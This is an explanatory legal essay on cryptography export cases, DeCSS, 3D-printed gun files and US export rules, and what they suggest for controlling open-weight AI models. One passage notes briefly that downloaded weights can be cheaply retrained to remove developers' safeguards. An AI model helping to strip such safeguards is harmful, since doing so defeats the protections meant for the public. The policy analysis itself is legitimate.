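# Can a state confine published code to its territory? Cryptography, DeCSS and gun files as precedents for open-weight AI models

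## What confining code to a territory means

A state confines code to a territory when it uses law to stop a computer program, or a file that does similar work, from entering or leaving the area it governs. The idea comes from controls on goods. A crate of rifles has to pass through a port or road crossing, where an official can open it, but a program can leave over any internet connection, and the sender keeps a copy.

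Most of the legal experience comes from three disputes. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to post encryption software where foreigners could download it. Such software scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. Around 2000, film studios used a US copyright statute against websites that offered DeCSS, a small program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Since the 2010s, federal and state officials have fought Defense Distributed, a Texas company that puts files for 3D-printed guns online. The federal government wanted to keep encryption inside the country, New Jersey wants to keep gun files out of the state, and the studios wanted DeCSS removed from every website that a US court could reach. AI models that anyone can download now raise the question of whether the law can achieve each of these aims.

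### Code, weights and models

Programmers write source code, the text of a program in a language such as Python or JavaScript. Before a computer can run that text, another program must translate it into object code, which is in machine language and which few people can read. Krause (2026) makes this distinction in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a ruling of the federal appeals court for New Jersey and its neighbours, but concedes that the design files used in 3D printing may not fit neatly into either category. The distinction matters because US judges have found it easier to see source code as a form of expression, and because one of the main export rules covers source code but not object code.

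Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. No programmer writes them line by line. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves. According to a footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the weights and the model's architecture (the design of the network that the numbers fit into) together make up the whole working model.

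An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, run and modify. "Open-source" is a stricter term, which traditionally implies that the code and training data are public too. Many developers who call a release open withhold both. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it questions and get answers over the internet without receiving the weights.

A government can cut off access to a hosted model by giving an order to the company that runs it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter directing it to deny foreign nationals access to two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all users everywhere. Whatever its legal merits, the letter worked at once because the company held the only copies that its customers could use. Such a letter could not cut off access to an open-weight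 model. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button" because people can copy and pass on the weights indefinitely, and can retrain them cheaply to remove the developer's safeguards. Licence terms do not control use very well either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

### Four moments at which a state can act

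The earliest a state can act is before release, by requiring the publisher to obtain permission, as the encryption rules of the 1990s did. No copies are in circulation yet, so a refusal can be fully effective. Acting this early also interferes most directly with publication.

A publisher can also offer a geo-restricted download, which turns some people away according to where they are or claim to be. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its site and refuses those outside the United States, along with people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. US export rules require similar screening for certain encryption products. The publisher's system must check whether the network address of a requesting computer in most foreign countries suggests a government user, warn every recipient that export controls apply, and obtain each recipient's acknowledgement. These checks depend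 on what the requester's connection and answers reveal, and they do not physically limit what an accepted recipient does with the file.

A state can also act against copies already made, by ordering a website to take a file down or by suing whoever reposts it. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a letter threatening legal action, and the company removed its gun files from the web. But from August to November it mailed the same files to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

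Last, a state can regulate use, regardless of how the user got the file. The law New Jersey passed in November 2018 has one clause on distributing gun files and another that makes it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence. The second clause applies even to someone who has had the file for years. Using an AI model requires computing power, which gives the state something physical to regulate. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It requires licences for sending advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

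### Export, deemed export and the two US rulebooks

Two sets of US regulations govern the exports discussed here. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover nearly everything else, including civilian goods and software with military uses. An item on the State Department's list falls outside the Commerce Department's rules, so moving an item from one set of rules to the other can change what its publisher may do.

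The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) both exempt information that is already public, but they differ on what counts as public. Under the State Department's *Purpose and Definitions*, the opening part of the ITAR, unlimited release to the public counts only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency". The same part also lists bookshops, libraries and open conferences in the United States, without that condition. The EAR require no approval, and posting a file on a public website is enough.

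Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, "export" covers shipment or transmission out of the United States by any means. It also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, so emailing controlled object code from Boston to Berlin is an export, but handing it to a German visitor in Boston is not.

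The law treats a deemed export as a shipment to the recipient's country, but the EAR and the ITAR define that country differently. Suppose an engineer was born in Iran, later became a Canadian citizen, and works in Boston on a temporary visa. Under the EAR, showing that engineer controlled source code is an export to Canada, the most recent country of citizenship. Under the ITAR, showing the same engineer controlled technical data is an export to both Canada and Iran, because past citizenships also count.

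The EAR explicitly treat putting encryption software on a website that people outside the United States can reach as an export, unless the publisher takes precautions "adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". The general definition of export has no such provision. For most other software, the question of whether posting a file is an export seldom comes up, because a file that is open to everyone is usually not subject to the EAR at all, under a section headed "Published".

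### How 15 CFR 734.7 works

That section, *§ 734.7 Published* in Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has three paragraphs. The wording here follows the eCFR, the government's online edition, as it stood on 13 August 2026.

Paragraph (a) is the general rule. Unclassified technology or software is "published", and so not subject to the EAR, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Five examples follow:

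- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy;
- libraries and other public collections;
- unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show open to the interested public;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a public website;
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to co-authors, editors, researchers or conference organisers, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it.

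The test is whether the software has been published, regardless of how powerful or dangerous it is. A published item is outside the Commerce Department's jurisdiction under these regulations, so the publisher has no licence to apply for. An item that is "subject to the EAR" may still not need a licence, depending on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

Paragraph (b) is the exception for encryption, a remnant of the controls of the 1990s. Published encryption software stays subject to the EAR unless it is object code and the matching source code meets the light conditions in BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*. Under that section, publicly available encryption source code is outside the EAR, and only a publisher whose program uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly meaning proprietary or unpublished methods, must first email the government a copy or the web address. *Non-Standard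 Cryptography*, the Linux Foundation's guide for open-source developers, reduces this to whether the code is public and, if its methods are non-standard, whether someone has sent the email.

Little of the exception remains in practice, but the reasoning behind it survives in the text of the regulations. BIS says it controls encryption software because of its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any ideas the code might convey. The drafters cared about how close the code was to running on a computer, which leads to an odd distinction in a note elsewhere in the regulations. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk is, until it meets the conditions above.

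Paragraph (c), which grew out of the fight over Defense Distributed, applies that concern to guns. Software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), remains subject to the EAR if someone posts it on the internet in an electronic format and it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The paragraph's two example formats are AMF, which describes a three-dimensional object for a printer, and G-code, which controls a machine tool's movements. All the conditions must be met, so the paragraph does not cover a drawing in a printed magazine or a design file that still needs conversion before a printer can use it. Paragraph (c) does not let publishers release files that meet the conditions by sending an email, as they can with encryption code.

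The section's two exceptions thus reflect the disputes over cryptography and gun files. It has no exception for DeCSS because that dispute concerned copyright, not exports. Neither exception mentions model weights, and people disagree about whether paragraph (a) therefore exempts them from export controls.

### What US speech law adds, and where it stops

A publisher who loses under the export rules can still invoke the free speech protection in the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Three doctrines come up repeatedly in these cases.

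Coverage is the threshold question of whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all. A First Amendment claim can still fail when the activity is covered. Krause quotes the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who wrote that covered acts have only "a facial claim to be considered".

A prior restraint is a rule that forbids publication in advance or requires official permission for it. US courts are especially suspicious of such rules, and a licence requirement for posting code could easily count as a prior restraint.

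Intermediate scrutiny is the middle of three tests that US courts apply to laws burdening speech. Many regulations pass this test, which requires the government to show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and to burden speech no more than that interest requires.

None of this binds another state. A Chinese or French court applies its own constitution, so a US ruling in a publisher's favor has no force in China. The EAR include a reminder that complying with US rules does not excuse anyone from foreign law, or vice versa.

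Even within the United States, the old cases carry unequal weight. A court must follow binding precedent. Supreme Court decisions on federal law bind every US court, and a federal appeals court's decisions bind the trial courts in its region. A ruling from elsewhere is persuasive, so a judge may adopt it or explain why not. When Judge Krause and two colleagues considered the gun files in 2026, they could draw on three rulings about code that courts in other regions had issued between 1999 and 2001. They agreed with all three that the First Amendment can cover code, but rejected one court's comparison of source code to sheet music. They found another of the rulings, *Bernstein*, "illuminating" even though it binds no court. The court that issued it had withdrawn the opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it.

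An analogy is weaker still, because the earlier case concerned a different kind of thing and its value depends on how alike the two things are. The rulings on encryption, DeCSS and gun files are all analogies for model weights, since none of them dealt with numbers that a machine learned from data. An advocate who cites *Bernstein* for the freedom to release an AI model is therefore relying on a withdrawn opinion about encryption code. The argument may still be good, but it has to be judged on its reasoning.

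### Four views and four disputed points

People who argue about published code tend to hold one or more of these views, which are not all exclusive:

- Publication ends territorial control. Holders of this view rely on the cryptography export cases of the 1990s.
- A state may ban code that works as a tool, whatever it also expresses. The DeCSS cases are the main support.
- A state may forbid delivery into its own territory, even if the file stays legal elsewhere. This view draws on the gun-file cases.
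- A state can still govern hosts, chips and users after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can work at the right chokepoints.

For open-weight models, the choice among them turns on four disputed points:

- whether model weights are speech, which Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls unclear;
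- whether releasing weights is an export;
- what a publisher achieves in law with a geo-restricted download, or with a territorial licence clause, meaning a term that grants no rights to people or companies in named places;
- how far copies spread in practice, and how much a restriction slows them.

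## The view that publication ends territorial control: the cryptography export cases

People who hold this view argue that publishing code is speech and that nobody can recall the copies once the code is public. They conclude that a state that requires its citizens to obtain a licence before publishing burdens them without keeping the code within its borders.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group, argued along these lines in the 1990s and again in 2026, after the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models. EFF wrote in its 2026 statement that its earlier challenges to the encryption rules had helped establish that the First Amendment protects code. It granted that AI models "raise new questions" but saw the same constitutional concerns in restricting access to them. It called export controls "uniquely susceptible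 to abuse", and especially suspect when officials impose them without clear standards.

Only part of the older argument fits that dispute. Fable and Mythos were hosted models, so there were no public copies to recall, and the order cut off all users, including those abroad. EFF relied on the claim about speech. It left room for some state regulation of AI, writing that real cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations". In the encryption disputes, all three steps of the argument mattered at once, because the software was already abroad while the government still required licences to export it.

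### PGP leaves the country

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled encryption software as a weapon. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted the US Munitions List, which covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" as well as tanks and radar. The government wanted to keep intercepting foreign communications, and officials told the courts that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets evade interception. According to EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, one graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption method had to submit his ideas to the government for review, register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence.

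Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting and signing messages. The Independent reported that a friend copied it to the internet. In June 1991 it appeared on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. Federal prosecutors in California began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), he maintained throughout that he had not put the program online himself. His lawyer said, in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, that he "gave it to friends" as a political statement and wanted people to pass it around.

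On 11 January 1996, prosecutors closed the Zimmermann investigation and decided not to prosecute. William Keane, the assistant US attorney in charge, informed the defence in a short letter, which Dubois passed on to supporters in *Dubois' email announcement of the investigations end*. Keane declined to explain the decision, but he warned the public against "concluding the Internet is now free for export" in a newspaper remark that McCullagh (1996) relayed to a cryptography mailing list in *Zimmermann case is dropped*.

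The investigation set no legal precedent, because no judge ever decided whether posting PGP on Usenet was an illegal export. But it gives the first view factual support, since people all over the world could still get PGP after Zimmermann had spent three years facing possible prosecution.

Meanwhile PGP's supporters had found a legal way to send it abroad. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a printed book. Hortmann (1995), in *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book*, described turning the pages back into a program at the University of Bremen in Germany. According to the book's foreword, exporting it might be illegal because the State Department had not ruled on its status. Hortmann observed that international book distributors did not seem to take any notice of this warning.

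Activists repeated the exercise on a larger scale with PGP 5.0 in 1997. Zimmermann's company printed the source code in a set of books. In a legal notice reproduced in the OpenBSD Handbook, the company pointed out that US export regulations did not cover printed encryption code. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, volunteers bought the 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages, took them to Norway and ran them through text-recognition software. Their organiser stressed that Zimmermann and his company had no part in their effort.

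The books show that the rules could not keep the code in the country, but also that the rules had some effect. Hortmann complained that producing legal versions of PGP outside the United States had always been awkward and took a lot of extra work. Scanning 6,000 pages would have been unnecessary if a lawful download had been available.

### Karn: the book and the disk

Phil Karn, a network engineer, set out to show that export controls treated printed code differently from the same code on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several ciphers. Within three weeks the department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, which the department classified as a "defense article". His website on the dispute,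 *The Applied Cryptography Case*, gives the government's position the subtitle "Only Americans Can Type!" Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List, which left only the constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered source code. He then applied intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to control the disk for what it would help foreigners do, not because of any idea on it.

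Karn replied that the same algorithms were already widely available in other countries, so the restriction achieved nothing. These were the second and third steps of the argument, and Judge Richey would not consider them. He wrote that whether the spread of encryption harmed the United States was a foreign-policy judgment for the President, and that this judgment stood "despite the availability of cryptographic software through the Internet". He also thought Karn could not genuinely dispute the more modest point that, without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from.

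Richey saw no constitutional problem in treating the book and the disk differently either, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. A foreign intelligence service could easily have someone type in the code, but the test for this claim required only that the distinction be rational, and a rule can meet that test while doing very little good.

### The move to the Commerce Department

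In November 1996 President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules on 30 December. Such encryption was no longer legally a munition, but publishers gained little. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged in a 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, that the new rules "maintained largely the same export licensing policy".

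The Commerce Department's rules, the EAR, treated encryption software more strictly than other software. They had exceptions for software that was publicly available, came out of fundamental research or was already available from foreign sources, but none of these applied to encryption. Posting encryption software online counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions against foreign access. Printed source code remained exempt, though the department reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan, such as the code in the PGP books.

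The transfer also set back the plaintiffs. Karn had to apply again to a new department, which also refused him. Daniel Bernstein, the other main plaintiff, won a ruling against the State Department's rules in December 1996, just as those rules stopped applying to him.

### Bernstein: the Snuffle program

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption method built around a one-way hash function. Such a function turns any input into an output, usually a short one, from which nobody can feasibly work back to the input. The State Department controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, because anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption method, and he wrote Snuffle partly to demonstrate this. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody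 supplied one.

According to Brockmeier (2003), *Bernstein wins, sort of*, Bernstein asked the State Department in June 1992 whether he could post the Snuffle code to a Usenet group on cryptography. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and an academic paper explaining the mathematics. It did not drop the requirement for the paper until June 1995, four months after he sued.

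Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she became the first judge to hold that source code is speech under the First Amendment, finding "no meaningful difference" between a programming language and German or French. In December she held that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In August 1997 she held that the Commerce Department scheme that replaced it was also an unconstitutional prior restraint, and ordered the government not to enforce it against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. The order never took practical effect, because she suspended it while the government appealed.

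The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* on 6 May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the rules as written without applying for a licence, which lawyers call a facial challenge. He could if the rules gave officials wide discretion and were closely enough connected to expression.

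Officials clearly had discretion, because the regulations let them refuse any export they thought inconsistent with US "national security and foreign policy interests" and gave no further guidance. To decide whether source code was expressive, Fletcher relied on statements from cryptographers and programmers, which the government had not rebutted. She concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test it.

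The government answered that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that source code cannot run until someone has translated it into object code, and that programmers write it partly for one another to read. More fundamentally, she rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove all constitutional protection. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this could not entitle the government to license speech.

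She then found that the licensing scheme lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires when officials review speech in advance, which include a short, fixed time limit and a prompt route to a court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but there was no time limit after a referral. Internal appeals had no firm deadline, and applicants could not go to court over the final decision.

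In a footnote, Fletcher wrote that the government could not defend the rules on the ground that they covered only exports. The right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, and cutting him off from a foreign audience burdened that right too. Because the rules treated internet posting as an export, they also limited what he could say to other Americans. Bernstein had filed sworn statements from two other people affected by the rules. One was a programmer whom the State Department had found in violation for posting an encryption program. The other was Peter Junger, a law professor who said he had censored his own work.

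The holding was nevertheless narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive", Fletcher wrote, adding that much of it surely is not. The majority took no position on object code. It noted that the government had not tried to prove that publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation, which is one of the few grounds that can justify a prior restraint. The majority objected mostly to the procedure, which had vague criteria, open-ended delays and no access to a court, and a government could correct all of these and still require a licence.

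Judge Myron Bright joined the majority opinion but saw merit in the dissent, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. The dissenter, Judge Thomas Nelson, considered encryption code "inherently a functional device". He argued that most people who obtain it want to hide their messages, not discuss the code. He therefore considered exporting it to be conduct, and reasoned that a rule about conduct is not open to a facial challenge merely because academics sometimes engage in that conduct to make a point. Nelson would still have sent the case back to the trial court so that Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work.

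The opinion stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug of the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in a two-sentence order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), and announced that a majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel.

### Junger: the course website

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted to post some encryption programs he had written to his course website, to show students how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how it classified the programs, and it decided that four of the five needed an export licence. The first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, could be exported freely on paper, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software.

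Judge James Gwin ruled against Peter Junger in July 1998. Gwin wrote that in the great majority of cases, people export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". The dissent in *Bernstein* borrowed heavily from this reasoning.

In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, unanimously reversed Gwin on 4 April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate (a comparison that Krause and her colleagues rejected in 2026). He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. What the code can do matters at a later step, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it.

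Under intermediate scrutiny, Martin wrote, the government has to show that the harms are real and that its rule will "in fact alleviate these harms in a direct and material way". He added that national security can outweigh speech, but that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did here. Because the Commerce Department had amended its rules after the oral argument, the court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version, starting with whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to it.

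### The rule of January 2000

The amendment took effect on 14 January 2000, while the Ninth Circuit's rehearing was still pending. It made published encryption source code, in Karn's words, "effectively freely exportable", on the one condition that anyone posting it notify the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency at the same time. In a letter that month, quoted in McCullagh (2003), *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, Bernstein's lawyers objected that nobody had to do so when publishing the same code on paper. The rules still treated electronic and printed code differently, but they restricted electronic publication much less than before.

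Later accounts sometimes overstate how strict the rule was. Brockmeier wrote in 2003 that exporting encryption software anywhere but Canada required a licence, with an exception only for authentication and digital signatures. A reader, Greg Roelofs, corrected him in a comment below the article. A June 2002 clarification let publishers export publicly available source code, and the object code made from it, once they had sent the government a notice or a copy. Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, was already relying on this procedure.

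The duty has since become lighter, and only publishers whose code uses non-standard cryptography must now email the government. Under the BIS rule, a publisher who sends the code's web address has to write again only if the address changes, while one who sends a copy must send another whenever the cryptography changes. The code still counts as public if the publisher charges a royalty on products built from it. A researcher in Bernstein's position who posted a new cipher before describing it anywhere else might still have to send the email, but would not have to wait for an answer.

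In principle, exporting unpublished encryption anywhere except Canada still requires a licence, although an exception in the regulations covers most products. The 2000 rule therefore ended the government's attempt to control published source code, but it did not end export controls on encryption generally.

### How the three lawsuits ended

Karn's case ended first. After the 1996 transfer, the appeals court in Washington had sent it back to the trial court, where Richey's successor, Judge Louis Oberdorfer, agreed in February 1999 to hear evidence. The new rule came before any judgment, and Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. He admitted that this was less satisfying than winning, but said that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

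Junger settled. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, he explains that he did not want to risk the Sixth Circuit victory in further proceedings, even though he considered the new rules constitutionally questionable. The settlement preserved the ruling that source code is protected, but it also meant that no court ever subjected the rules to the intermediate scrutiny Martin had described.

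Accounts differ on when and why Bernstein's case ended. In April 2000 the Ninth Circuit returned it to Patel without rehearing it, and Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge what was left of the rules. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel gave judgment for the government on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he could not show the rules threatened him. Brockmeier writes that she dismissed the claims against the Commerce Department for lack of standing on 28 July and those against the State Department in October. McCullagh reported a single dismissal on 15 October. Bernstein's own chronology on cr.yp.to gives the ground as ripeness, meaning the dispute was not yet concrete enough for a court.

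The best evidence is *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), a press release of 15 October, because it quotes Patel's order. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, had said the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. For example, he said researchers working together at conferences would not have to email the government whenever they changed an algorithm. Patel cited his "repeated assurances" and dismissed the case. She wrote that Bernstein could return "if and when there is a concrete threat of enforcement" against him for a specific activity.

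That sentence is compatible with either standing or ripeness, and the difference matters little here. The accounts agree on the main point, that Patel never decided whether the rules in force after 2000 were constitutional. Neither Bernstein nor the government won a final judgment on that question.

### What the rulings support

The only appellate ruling to strike down the encryption export rules was the Ninth Circuit's, and it has had no force since September 1999. Patel's decisions concerned rules that the government later replaced, and a trial court's decisions do not bind other judges. The Sixth Circuit's decision still stands and binds trial courts in its four states, but it establishes only that the First Amendment covers source code and that the government must justify a restriction with evidence.

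EFF's slogan that code is speech is therefore accurate for source code, but that does not rule out every licensing requirement. Richey upheld the controls even after assuming that the code was speech, and Martin expressly allowed that national security might prevail. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and an appeal to a judge would meet most of Fletcher's objections, though the government would still have to defend it on its merits.

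On the merits, the judges differed over this view's central claim, that control fails once copies are abroad. Richey treated it as a question for the President. Under Martin's test, a publisher could raise it in court, since a rule can hardly relieve a harm in a "direct and material way" if foreigners already have the software. But Martin did not say how much weight he would give foreign copies. The government could have answered, as Richey did, that slowing the supply has some value even when it cannot be stopped, though neither side ever had to prove its case.

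### Why the government gave way

Supporters of the first view can reply that they do not need a final judgment, because the government's retreat is itself evidence that its export controls had failed. They can argue that the government would have kept the controls if they had been working. Karn's code had been on foreign websites for years before the government lifted export controls on it, and PGP had crossed the Atlantic both online and in print.

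The timing suggests that the courts also contributed to the relaxation of controls. The government issued the 2000 rule eight months after Fletcher's opinion and gave the 2002 assurances during a hearing. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post with the same title as the page that carries Junger's statement, described the government's method as "strategic amelioration of rules whenever they looked about to be struck down", combined with promises not to prosecute. Bernstein's lawyers made the same complaint, and McCullagh reported that people credited the three lawsuits with forcing the government to scale back.

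The government denied the charge for the 1996 transfer. In its 2002 brief, it pointed out that the President had announced the transfer three weeks before Patel ruled against the State Department. That is correct, but Patel had already held in April 1996 that source code was speech, so officials had reason to expect an unfavorable ruling. A stronger objection to the litigation theory is that the transfer conceded so little. The substantial concession came in January 2000, when defeat was possible but far from certain, because the government had just persuaded the Ninth Circuit to withdraw the opinion against it.

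The rival explanation is commercial pressure. When the Zimmermann investigation ended in 1996, The Independent reported that US companies had been urging the government to let them compete with foreign firms already selling encryption packages like PGP. The newspaper wrote that the government had resisted, but that the wide availability of a free program would make the companies' case hard to deny. Business also took an interest in the lawsuits. In Bernstein's appeal, the National Association of Manufacturers joined the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch in a brief.

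This evidence shows that there was pressure four years before the rule changed, but not that the pressure was decisive. The commercial explanation also depends partly on the one it is supposed to replace. American companies could complain of lost sales only because foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, which is what Karn had told Richey. But availability abroad was not enough by itself to end the controls. PGP had been circulating for more than eight years by January 2000, and for most of that time the government kept defending its controls in court.

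Each pressure probably explains a different part of the retreat. Karn, Bernstein and Junger had asked for the freedom to publish source code, which companies selling finished software needed less. Those companies wanted the broad exceptions for commercial encryption. Publishers of open-weight models can make the same speech argument, but they may not have the same commercial support. A company that sells access to a hosted model loses no sales when the government forbids others to publish their weights, and it may gain some.

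## The view that a state may ban code that works as a tool: the DeCSS cases

People who hold this view accept that code can be speech, but they argue that a state may forbid people to distribute a program that opens a lock because of what the program does, even if programmers also learn from reading it. Judge Lewis Kaplan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York made this argument in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes*, decided in August 2000. He wrote that an assassin's political motive does not protect the killing, and he thought a society must be able to regulate computer viruses, which are also code.

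Kaplan also thought the ease of copying made restrictions more urgent. Once a program has spread widely, he reasoned, nobody can trace each person who misuses it, so the law has to act against the people who distribute it. Those who think publication ends territorial control conclude instead that easy copying makes restrictions futile.

### What CSS did and what DeCSS undid

Digital files, unlike videotapes, can be copied repeatedly without losing quality, so the film studios were reluctant to sell films on DVD until they had a way to protect them. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had presented to them.

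CSS scrambles the picture and sound files on a disc with an encryption algorithm, a mathematical procedure whose result depends on secret numbers called keys. To unscramble the film, a player needs the algorithm, keys stored on the disc and a key stored in the player. Manufacturers could get player keys only under a licence that required them to keep the keys secret and barred them from building equipment that put out a digital signal suitable for copying.

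In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed software player, recovered the algorithm and keys, and used them to write DeCSS. The program copied the film on a DVD to the computer's hard disk as an ordinary, unscrambled file. The studios' expert needed 20 to 45 minutes to do this with *Sleepless in Seattle*. Another free program could then shrink the file to fit on a blank CD, which cost about a dollar.

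It was less clear how far CSS itself had prevented copying. Defence experts said that anyone could copy a scrambled disc bit by bit and get another disc that played. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit conceded that the trial record did not explain how CSS stopped copying. The court relied on a more modest finding, which nobody had refuted, that something in CSS or in the licensed players made it hard to get a film into a form that people could send over the internet, and that DeCSS got round it.

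The two courts also read Johansen's motives differently. He testified that he wanted to play DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time. DeCSS ran only on Microsoft Windows because, he said, Linux could not yet read the file system used on DVDs. Kaplan did not believe that developing a Linux player was his only purpose. The appeals court thought the record suggested that he was trying to develop one.

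### The trafficking rule in New York

Congress had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in October 1998, partly to carry out an international copyright treaty. The act forbids people to break through a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A separate anti-trafficking rule forbids anyone to make, import, offer to the public or provide a technology for doing so. A technology falls under that rule if it meets any one of three tests:

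- its makers designed or produced it primarily to get round such a measure;
- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that;
- the person supplying it markets it for that use.

Eric Corley, who published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, posted DeCSS on the magazine's website in November 1999, at the end of an article about it. He testified that leaving out the code would have been like writing about a picture without printing it. Eight studios sued him and two other people in January 2000. The other two settled, and the studios later added Corley's company to the lawsuit.

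Kaplan found the statutory question easy. Corley's lawyers argued that CSS was too weak to "effectively" control access, since a teenager had broken it. Kaplan replied that this reading would limit the act to measures that nobody could break, which do not need legal protection. He also found it irrelevant whether Johansen had wanted a Linux player, because the act bans supplying the tool, whatever the reason for writing it. The act has an exception for reverse engineering that makes programs work together, but only the person who did the work may share the results, and only for that purpose. The exception did not cover Corley, who had copied DeCSS from someone else's website.

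The remaining issue was the First Amendment. Judge Jon Newman, who wrote the appeals court's November 2001 opinion upholding Kaplan's ruling, concluded that even object code is speech, a question on which the *Bernstein* majority had taken no position. He reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that experienced programmers can read object code. But he treated the level of protection as a separate question. DeCSS both informs programmers and instructs a computer, and in his view Congress had regulated only the second function. He compared the rule to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would not become censorship because some of the keys had a slogan stamped on them. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on posting DeCSS.

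Corley's lawyers objected that code is no different from a recipe or a blueprint, which also tells someone how to produce a result. Newman answered that a recipe achieves nothing until a person understands it, decides to follow it and does the cooking, whereas a program may need only a click to take effect. This is the main disagreement with *Bernstein*, in which Judge Fletcher had stressed that people read source code.

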